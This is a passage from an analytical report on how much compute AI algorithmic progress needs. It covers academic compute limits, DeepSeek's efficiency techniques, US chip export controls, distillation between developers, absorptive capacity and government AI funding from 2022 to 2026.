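Barnett then found that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

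Sorting the same list by date makes the conclusion look weaker. The third column uses a limit of 10^21 FLOP, a little below GPT-2's training compute.

| Period | Methods | Took less than 10^21 FLOP | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 2020–2021 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 18 | 7 |

This limit would have allowed half of the methods on the list but none of those from 2024, which typically took about 10^23 FLOP. The eight-H100 figure is also probably too generous, because Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the methods, and the others include six of the seven that took more than 10^23 FLOP.

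However, researchers may have used far more compute than they needed. A company with a large cluster will test a method on a large model because it has the compute to do so. Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of methods. If the trends continue, though, a typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at that level, 10 to 100 times below the resources used to train leading models in 2025, might slow progress.

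The catalogue also gives every method equal weight, so the Transformer counts the same as a program that splits text into tokens. A cap that allowed half the methods might therefore have allowed much more or much less than half the progress.

### Failed experiments and later tests

Barnett's totals include only published experiments. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of GPUs reported in 140 papers with the number their first authors gave in a survey. The authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46 percent of cases and fewer in 15 percent. Some said the extra GPUs had run experiments they left out of the paper.

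Nobody knows how much compute goes into ideas that fail. Suppose researchers try 20 ideas for each one that works, and each idea takes the same amount of compute. Finding the Transformer would then have taken 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still modest. Finding a typical method from 2024 would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, around four times the training compute of DeepMind's Gopher.

Some of the totals may also leave out large confirming runs. Barnett gives 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP for the Chinchilla scaling laws, but training the Chinchilla model took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the total can't include that run. Other researchers often run the large tests later and publish them separately.

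The catalogue also leaves out some older ideas. It includes the Transformer and DeepSeek's mixture of experts, but not the university papers from 2014 and 1991 that they grew out of. The share from universities, 7 out of 36, therefore understates how many of the ideas started there. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 methods listed for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek.

Companies may rely on large tests more than they need to. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that small models give misleading results mainly because researchers don't sufficiently tune the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 million parameters, only 8 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. A small test with poor settings can therefore make a good method look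 bad.

Lourie, Cho (who also worked on attention in 2014) and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so 256 runs at that size would take less than three days on four GPUs. Larger models take longer.

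Lourie and colleagues then used this approach to test whether a Transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each main step, a question that had taken the field years to settle. They found that normalising before each step works better as models grow, which is what developers already do. This is encouraging for researchers with little compute, but the answer was already known, as it was when Pearce and Song reproduced the Chinchilla correction with tiny models. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors build up when they predict the loss of much larger models, and that research on training data probably needs other techniques.

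### What university researchers can run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Most (85 percent) had no budget for renting cloud computers, and 17 percent reported pretraining models with fewer than a billion parameters. Several complained about long waits for GPUs, and one said these could last two or three days. The survey spread through social media and personal contacts, so its sample may not be representative, but Hao and colleagues also found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers.

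Four A100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take this long to repeat the experiments in some of the papers that Barnett catalogued:

| Method | Year | FLOP in the first paper | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 22 hours |
| Rotary encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | 2 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2 weeks |
| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 6 weeks |
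| DeepSeek's mixture of experts | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 8 years |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 25 years |

A good academic team can get more out of its hardware by using efficient software. The developers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would take 41 days to do the same training with standard software, but 18 days with the best combination of existing speed-ups. Some teams also have access to more GPUs. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), shared university clusters usually have a few hundred data-centre GPUs, and partnerships with companies can give access to tens of thousands.

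Money for exploratory work is also getting harder to win in the United States. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year while the number of new grants fell by about a fifth. The success rate for applications fell from 26 to 19 percent. They take this as a sign that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects.

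Mistakes can also go uncorrected when academics run too few experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that connects images and text. People first credited its success to its training method, which contrasted matching and mismatched pairs of images and text. About three years later, controlled experiments showed that the method had been given too much credit. In the meantime, researchers had reason to keep refining it instead of trying others.

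### Building models and publishing ideas

Companies now build almost all leading models. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6 percent, came from companies. Companies and universities built five together, and a university built one alone. Epoch AI chose the models for their leading results, historical importance or many citations, so a developer without a large cluster has little chance of appearing on the list.

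Published research, by contrast, comes mostly from universities, which produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11 percent. The number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. This fall may reflect companies publishing less rather than having fewer ideas, since citation counts leave out unpublished work. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models.

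Research on large language models shows a similar shift. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) found that companies, especially Google, published the most in the early years, but universities such as Tsinghua had overtaken them by 2024. Only 13 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined were about pretraining, while almost half were about running finished models. The experiments most often used Llama, a family of models that Meta had trained and released. Much university research therefore depends on a company's compute, even when the researchers use only four GPUs.

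Published papers that used more powerful hardware were cited only slightly more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of the reported GPU capability but received only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and venue, ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation percentile 3.5 points higher.

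However, citations are a weak test of whether research improved any model. Only 39 percent of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the figures measure the largest set of GPUs rather than how long anyone used it. The sample also leaves out secret work at companies, where compute may matter most.

### An "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and was later OpenAI's chief scientist, said in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pretraining had given companies a low-risk way to invest, since more compute and data reliably produced a better model. But text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He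 said the next advances would need new ideas, as they had before 2020, "just with big computers".

Sutskever thinks today's models generalise much worse than people, who learn from far less data. He argued that testing a new idea takes some compute but not the largest amount available. AlexNet used two GPUs, and by his account no experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became famous only after people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total, so he has a financial interest in arguing that a smaller budget is enough.

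Hooker, known for the "hardware lottery" argument, made a related case in the 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) recounts one of its main examples, that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms the older Falcon with 180 billion. Hooker found the same trend over two years of entries on a public leaderboard. The essay credits much of the progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation and preference-based training. Hooker has a commercial interest too. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that Hooker's start-up, Adaption Labs, is trying to build models that need less computing power.

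The Falcon comparison shows that methods and data improved, but not that returns to compute fell. The small Llama 3 had 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon, so it took only about five times less training compute. It was also a newer model with better data and methods. Measuring returns to compute requires models of different sizes built with the same methods, and the larger Llama 3 models outperform the small one.

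Others thought the slowdown in scaling was temporary. Transformer, a news site about AI, noted that OpenAI had used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It attributed this to the time it takes to build data centres and to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to the earlier trend.

Within days of his interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI's pretraining loss, nearly flat when he gave the interview, began to fall quickly a few months later, in 2026. This counts against anyone who took him to mean that pretraining was exhausted, but it is consistent with his clarification. A lower loss on OpenAI's code doesn't show whether models now learn from as few examples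 as people do.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. The fairly small runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models fit Sutskever's description of new ideas on big computers. But Anthropic found its methods with a very large research budget, so its success isn't evidence that a company with much less compute could have found them.

Hooker's argument about techniques has held up better than the argument about size. OpenAI's o3 scored well above the much larger GPT-4.5 because of training after pretraining. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and attributes this to careful selection of training data. However, some of the newer techniques use a lot of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands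 of steps before it gets a single score to learn from, and Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more compute for this than for pretraining. Hooker's start-up also wants models to use more compute on harder questions, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' will eventually have little advantage, because each increase in compute lowers the loss by less. Their calculation assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text. It doesn't cover a company that uses its extra compute to find a better method and keeps that method secret.

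## Developers with little compute and developers with much, 2022–2026

If each increase in compute brings a smaller advantage, developers with few chips should be able to stay fairly close to those with many. US export controls offer a rough way to check this, because since 2022 they have limited Chinese developers' access to chips but not to published research.

### What the chip controls can test

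In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions for China that stayed within the limits, including the H800, which passes data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of the H100's 900, according to Dataku's *DeepSeek V3*. A year later the US government barred the H800 too, and it has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, but since 19 November 2026 a new rule has required licences for large rentals. The threshold is roughly the equivalent of 750 H100s, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

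This comparison is far from a randomised trial, because Chinese developers kept the chips they had bought before each ban, and some may have obtained banned ones. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of buying servers with GB300s, which are among Nvidia's newest chips, and of using others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they have.

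The controls also applied to a country with a great many AI researchers. Their effects can therefore show how developers with plenty of research labour cope with little compute, but not what happens to a country short of both.

### How DeepSeek economised

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. Sanderson and colleagues compare it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier and performed about as well as V3 or worse. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The FLOP figures use the standard approximation, applied to the parameters that each token passes through.

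| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |

Most of the saving came from mixture of experts. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and one more that processes every token. A router, learned during training, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. Llama uses 11 times as many parameters per token as V3 and took 11 times as many chip-hours to train.

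The experts are on different chips, so tokens constantly have to move between chips, which the H800 handles badly. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating. It later dropped the limit after redesigning how it splits the work, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. A Transformer generating text keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole passage again for each new word. With ordinary attention, a model of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a summary of 576 numbers, from which it can reconstruct what it needs. This does little for pretraining, but long texts take far fewer computing resources to process. It also helps in reinforcement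 learning, where the model generates a lot of text. V4 compresses the memory further, and with a million tokens of context, its larger version needs 27 percent of the calculation per token and 10 percent of the memory that V3.2 needed.

DeepSeek's third way of saving compute was low-precision training. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and which the H800 can multiply about twice as fast. Eight bits can represent only 256 different values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large number would not cause all the others to be rounded to zero, and it added up the results at higher precision.

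DeepSeek's figures are plausible, though some people doubted them. Dividing FLOP by chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour for both DeepSeek's model and Meta's. DeepSeek therefore needed no more from each H800 than Meta got from each H100, and it had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic.

At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training run cost about $5.6 million, and many people took this to be the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's paper says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, as Heise's *DeepSeek* and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* point out. It also excludes staff and failed runs. One estimate is that final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. If the same was true of DeepSeek, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $56 million. V3 was trained on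 2,048 chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of the same generation.

DeepSeek had little compute compared with American developers but a lot compared with universities. Its chief executive said that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money. This suggests that better methods could not fully make up for the bans.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

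The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, tracks the gap between the best US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index. According to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP read the earlier values off a chart, so they are approximate.

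Chip controls had hardly begun to limit Chinese developers when the gap was closing fastest, because they could legally buy the H800 until October 2023 and chips last for years. The first part of this record therefore doesn't show that the controls are unimportant.

As of late 2026, the best Chinese open models are some months behind the leading models. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is about 3 to 6 months behind, because it does slightly worse on reasoning tests than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This estimate covers only released models, and American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released.

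A developer with far fewer chips than the leaders may be only months behind them. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient, so that their effective compute grows twelvefold. A developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be 11 months behind. A lag of 3 to 6 months would mean that the leaders had 1.9 to 3.5 times as much effective compute. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 took about 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, counting only the 49 billion parameters it uses for each token. The largest American runs in 2025 used more than ten times as much, so DeepSeek seems to have made up a good part of its shortage through better methods, either its own or other people's.

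The new rule may show how much of the rest depended on rented chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newest generation of chips in Indonesia. At the late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one of these chips, the B300, that money would rent about 21 million chip-hours. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on much slower chips.

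If Moonshot kept its methods and the size of its training runs the same, halving its chips would double the time each run takes. Its forecast would then mean that about half of its compute is abroad and that its researchers don't expect to make up for the loss with more efficient methods. But nobody has published how much of its compute is abroad, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to describe the damage as large.

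Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has responded partly with better methods. Its next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, was due in November and may slip into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which it says performs like models of 2 to 3 trillion. Chips are part of the reason for the delay, but one source also blames American companies' safeguards against distillation.

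### Developers with large compute and less efficient methods

Many people in the field believe that Meta and xAI used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Their usual examples are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

The resources used to train Llama are public. Willison, in *deepseek v3*, notes that Meta used 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek had five more months, but at the sixfold yearly rate of the Rosetta Stone estimate, that explains only a factor of about two. Meta also knew about mixture of experts, but wrote that it had chosen a dense design to keep training stable. A company with enough chips can reasonably use more of them to lower the risk of failure, which substitutes compute for methods.

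xAI said that Grok 3 used ten times the compute of earlier leading models, but it didn't publish a FLOP count. Outside estimates are a few times 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 was among the best models in the world when it came out, less than two years after xAI was founded. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about as well and, by outside estimates, took much less compute. The estimates for both models are uncertain, and xAI has published too little about its methods for anyone to tell whether they were weak or the company simply used the chips it had.

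In both cases compute put the developer near the front, but only briefly. Compute alone guarantees little, as the older Falcon 180B shows. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released this model, which the small Llama 3 outperforms, in September 2023. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than that of DeepSeek-V3, which came out 15 months later. Nearly all of the difference in performance between the two models must come from methods and data.

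### How followers import progress

A developer that is behind can use what others have discovered, most openly through published papers. V4's design includes the Transformer from Google, multi-token prediction from researchers at Meta, and the Muon optimiser, which a small group published in 2024 and Moonshot, another Chinese company, then tested on larger models.

Followers can also learn from open models, which anyone can download, study and train further. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so the borrowing goes both ways. Followers also hire people with unpublished knowledge. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count researchers returning from the United States among China's American-derived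 capabilities, along with smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training tasks.

Distillation transfers skills from one model to another by training the second on the first's answers. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, says distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times.

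An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows both the power and the limits of distillation. The student was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and its teachers were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the range across the three teachers.

| Training | School-level word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
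| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Teachers' written reasoning | 52–55% | 12–16% |

Training on the reasoning helped far more than training on the answers for easy problems, but only a little more for hard ones. A starting score below 1 percent also suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format, which is quick to teach. Summaries of the reasoning helped too, though less than the full text, so hiding the full reasoning only partly protects a company.

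### Catch-up of up to 60-fold a year

All of these routes make it easier to match a capability level that another developer has already reached. Catch-up progress, the rate at which the training compute needed to do this falls, can be much faster than the three- to sixfold yearly gains estimated for methods in general.

An online analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16- to 60-fold a year. It used an index that averages ten tests and examined a series of scores from 5 to 65. For each score, the analyst found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores many models had reached was 57-fold.

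As a check, the analyst compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and took about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But it reasons at length before answering, and it costs more to use than the older and much larger model. Some of the compute had moved from training to use, which the estimate leaves out.

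A critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed, the next one will seem to show enormous progress even if its methods are ordinary. For example, DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama five months later with an eleventh of the compute, which works out to a more than 300-fold gain in compute efficiency per year.

The analyst then removed both models, and the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong about Llama, but still thought the method unreliable because the rate varied so much, from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Their estimates were fairly close in the end. The analyst's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200, and the critic's own forecast implied about 13-fold.

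Even these lower figures probably overstate how much methods have improved, because newer models may be better tuned to the tests and, as with DistilBERT, the calculation leaves out any teacher model's compute. Leaving it out is acceptable when predicting how soon a capability will spread, since followers can use the teacher. But the figures are little help in estimating how fast the same developers would advance with nobody ahead of them.

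A developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would match a given model after 7 months if the compute needed to do so fell 60-fold a year, after 10 months if it fell 16-fold, and after 26 months if it fell threefold.

### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

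According to SCSP, Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September 2026 Anthropic reported intercepting almost 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns. These are Anthropic's own counts, and they cover different periods.

These figures suggest that distillation is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek did much to close the gap but had by far the fewest exchanges, though it may have used other American models or escaped detection. The exchanges also produced little text compared with pretraining data. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 144 billion, about 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Distillation on this scale can teach a model how to reason or use tools, but the developer still has to pretrain a capable model first.

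The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's staff, who expected in October 2026 that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to 9 if they lost distillation completely, according to The News International. Assuming, as before, that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the extra 3 to 6 months correspond to a factor of 1.9 to 3.5 in effective compute. Distillation would then be important, but less so than the tenfold difference in training compute between V4 and the largest American runs.

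tilmanr and Schaeffer think that a lag in months is the wrong measure for anyone considering a slowdown. If American companies paused, the part of Chinese progress that comes from American models would slow too, while the homegrown part would continue. The size of each part would then determine how soon China caught up, and SCSP concedes that test scores can't separate them. The Shanghai researchers made a related warning about their own method, that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

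### Absorptive capacity

In 1989 and 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a firm needs to know a good deal about a subject already to recognise, understand and use valuable knowledge from outside, even when that knowledge is public. They called this ability absorptive capacity. A firm's research therefore produces new findings and also enables it to use other people's.

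In a simplified form of their model, a firm's useful knowledge is

Z = M + γ(M) × S

A firm's knowledge is M + γS, where M is its own research, S is the knowledge available outside, and γ is the share of S that it can absorb, which is between 0 and 1 and rises with M. Suppose S is 100 and γ is M/(M + 10). A firm that does no research absorbs nothing. With 10 units of its own research, it absorbs half of what is available and has 60 units of knowledge, and with 30 it has 105. The first 10 units of research add six times as much knowledge as they would if there were nothing to absorb. Published research can therefore give a firm more reason to do its own, although one might expect it to encourage firms to do less.

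Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on American manufacturers, not on AI companies. They also used it to explain why firms pay for basic research whose results their rivals can use. A firm that understands the underlying science can tell sooner which outside discoveries matter.

DeepSeek's use of hyper-connections fits the theory well. Researchers at ByteDance published hyper-connections, which replace the single path of a residual connection with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to mix them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many of these layers. If each mixing step enlarges the signal by 10 percent, for example, 60 layers enlarge it about 300-fold.

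DeepSeek solved this by allowing only mixing tables with no negative entries, in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a table can average the signals but never amplify them, however many layers there are. Anyone could read the original paper, but using its method in a model of V4's size took people who could find out why the method failed and who knew the relevant mathematics. Interconnects makes a similar point about V3, estimating that only three to five other laboratories in the world had done this kind of optimisation well.

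xAI might look like a counterexample, since it reached the front so quickly by building an enormous cluster. But its founding team included Jimmy Ba, who co-invented the Adam optimiser, and Christian Szegedy, who co-invented batch normalisation. It had bought absorptive capacity along with its chips.

Distillation fits this pattern less well, because a team with a decent open model and access to a stronger one can copy useful skills without knowing how the stronger model's developers produced them. The Shanghai project needed some judgement in choosing examples, but far less expertise than V4. This may be why distillation spread so widely. It may also be why the owner of the stronger model can stop it by blocking accounts, whereas nobody can take away what a company's researchers have already learned from a published paper.

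DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta and xAI all had strong research teams, and none of these cases includes a developer with abundant chips and hardly any researchers. Comparing them therefore shows how far strong teams can make up for scarce compute or rely on abundant compute. It can't show how much absorptive capacity a developer needs, or whether that capacity has to come from basic research rather than from experience of building large models.

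## What governments fund, 2023–2026

Governments pay for much of the university research and training that gives a country its absorptive capacity, and many now also buy compute. Announcements are a poor guide to how they divide their money, because a headline figure may cover one year or five, include money that agencies already had, or count private investment that a government only hopes to attract. This table separates planned funding from money already voted, awarded or spent. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

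| Who and what for | Announced, planned or requested | Voted, awarded or spent |
|---|---|---|
| US companies, mostly data centres | More than $600 billion for 2026 (February 2026) | About $400 billion (2025) |
| US, National Science Foundation, all sciences | $3.96 billion for 2027 (April 2026) | $8.75 billion voted for 2026 |
| US, Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion (July 2026) | $159 million in one round of awards (October 2026) |
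| US, shared AI computing for researchers | $135 million (August and September 2026) | – |
| UK, public compute | Up to £1.75 billion (June 2025) | £225 million for Isambard-AI (opened July 2025) |
| UK, AI research and skills | £1.6 billion for 2026–2030 (February 2026) and £60 million for two university laboratories (June 2026) | – |
| EU, AI gigafactories | €20 billion, partly private (February 2025) | About €500 million for the JUPITER supercomputer (opened September 2025) |
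| EU, AI research | More than €3 billion a year (October 2025) | About half that |
| China, AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan (January 2025) | – |
| China, computing hubs | – | 43.5 billion yuan (to June 2024) |
| China, basic research in all fields | – | About 250 billion yuan (2024) |
| Canada, compute | C$2 billion (April 2024) and C$926 million (November 2025) | Up to C$240 million committed to one company (December 2024) |
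| Canada, recruiting researchers in all fields | C$1.7 billion (November 2025) | – |
| India, national AI mission | 104 billion rupees over five years, 44 percent of it for compute (March 2024) | 8 billion rupees in the revised 2025–26 budget |

Few figures in the last column record actual spending. Agencies pay out an award over several years, and a voted budget can go unspent.

### The United States

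American companies supply nearly all of the country's AI compute. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone made about $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, twice the federal research and development budget of around $200 billion. The government helps by speeding up permits and offering federal land, but it buys few chips, and its own spending decisions are mainly about research.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the reasoning in the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (July 2026). In the 1960s the federal government funded over 70 percent of American basic research. It now funds 40 percent, and industry's share has grown to well over 35 percent. In AI, companies own supercomputers worth tens of billions of dollars and can outbid any university for staff. Kratsios nevertheless calls academic researchers essential, because they do foundational work on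 new algorithms that companies "have less incentive to pursue". He warns that this research will wither unless academics get access to computing on the scale that leading companies have. The US government's official position is therefore that discovery needs basic research outside the big companies.

His remedies include company PhD programmes, joint centres and grants to independent research organisations. Chow (2026) describes the plan in *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* as a shift of federal money away from universities, justified by competition with China. Agencies that control at least $3 billion of research money had 90 days to submit their plans, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (The Next Web).

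The administration's budget request is hard to reconcile with that argument. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the largest federal funder of university computer science. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the request would cut the NSF's budget by 55 percent. Its spending on AI, one of its priorities, would also fall, to $655 million. The NSF estimates that it would fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent. Even in 2021, when money was less tight, its director testified that it could pay for only half of the proposals that deserved support.

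The request would cut research and education by 58 percent, but the account for building large facilities by only 31 percent. That account would still provide $81.5 million for a new supercomputing centre in Texas.

Congress may not agree to any of this. The administration asked for a similar cut for 2026, and Congress approved $8.75 billion instead. But the money Congress approves doesn't always reach researchers. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the agency was holding up. He said he didn't know the details and that the agency needed to be "more deliberative". He also said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

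The best-known new programme is the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy has led since it began in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting government supercomputers, laboratories and datasets to AI systems. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies but did not break them down into compute, grants and people. Kovac notes that the money will come from existing agencies, including the NSF and NASA. Much of it therefore seems to be redirected from existing research budgets rather than added to them.

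The Genesis announcement lists 18 challenges, such as finding treatments for childhood cancer, planning the power grid and designing parts for nuclear weapons. One is to improve microchips, including chips for AI, but none has better AI methods as its main goal. A consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory builds AI models for science, but Genesis is mostly a plan to use AI in research, so it can't replace NSF grants for research on AI.

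The Genesis Mission is short of money. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis. Companies have promised $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and similar help rather than cash. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said "we are limited by funding". Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

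Some of the money goes to people. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) also reports $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship. These awards were announced alongside a package of more than $6 billion, but that total combines agencies with companies, universities and charities, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026).

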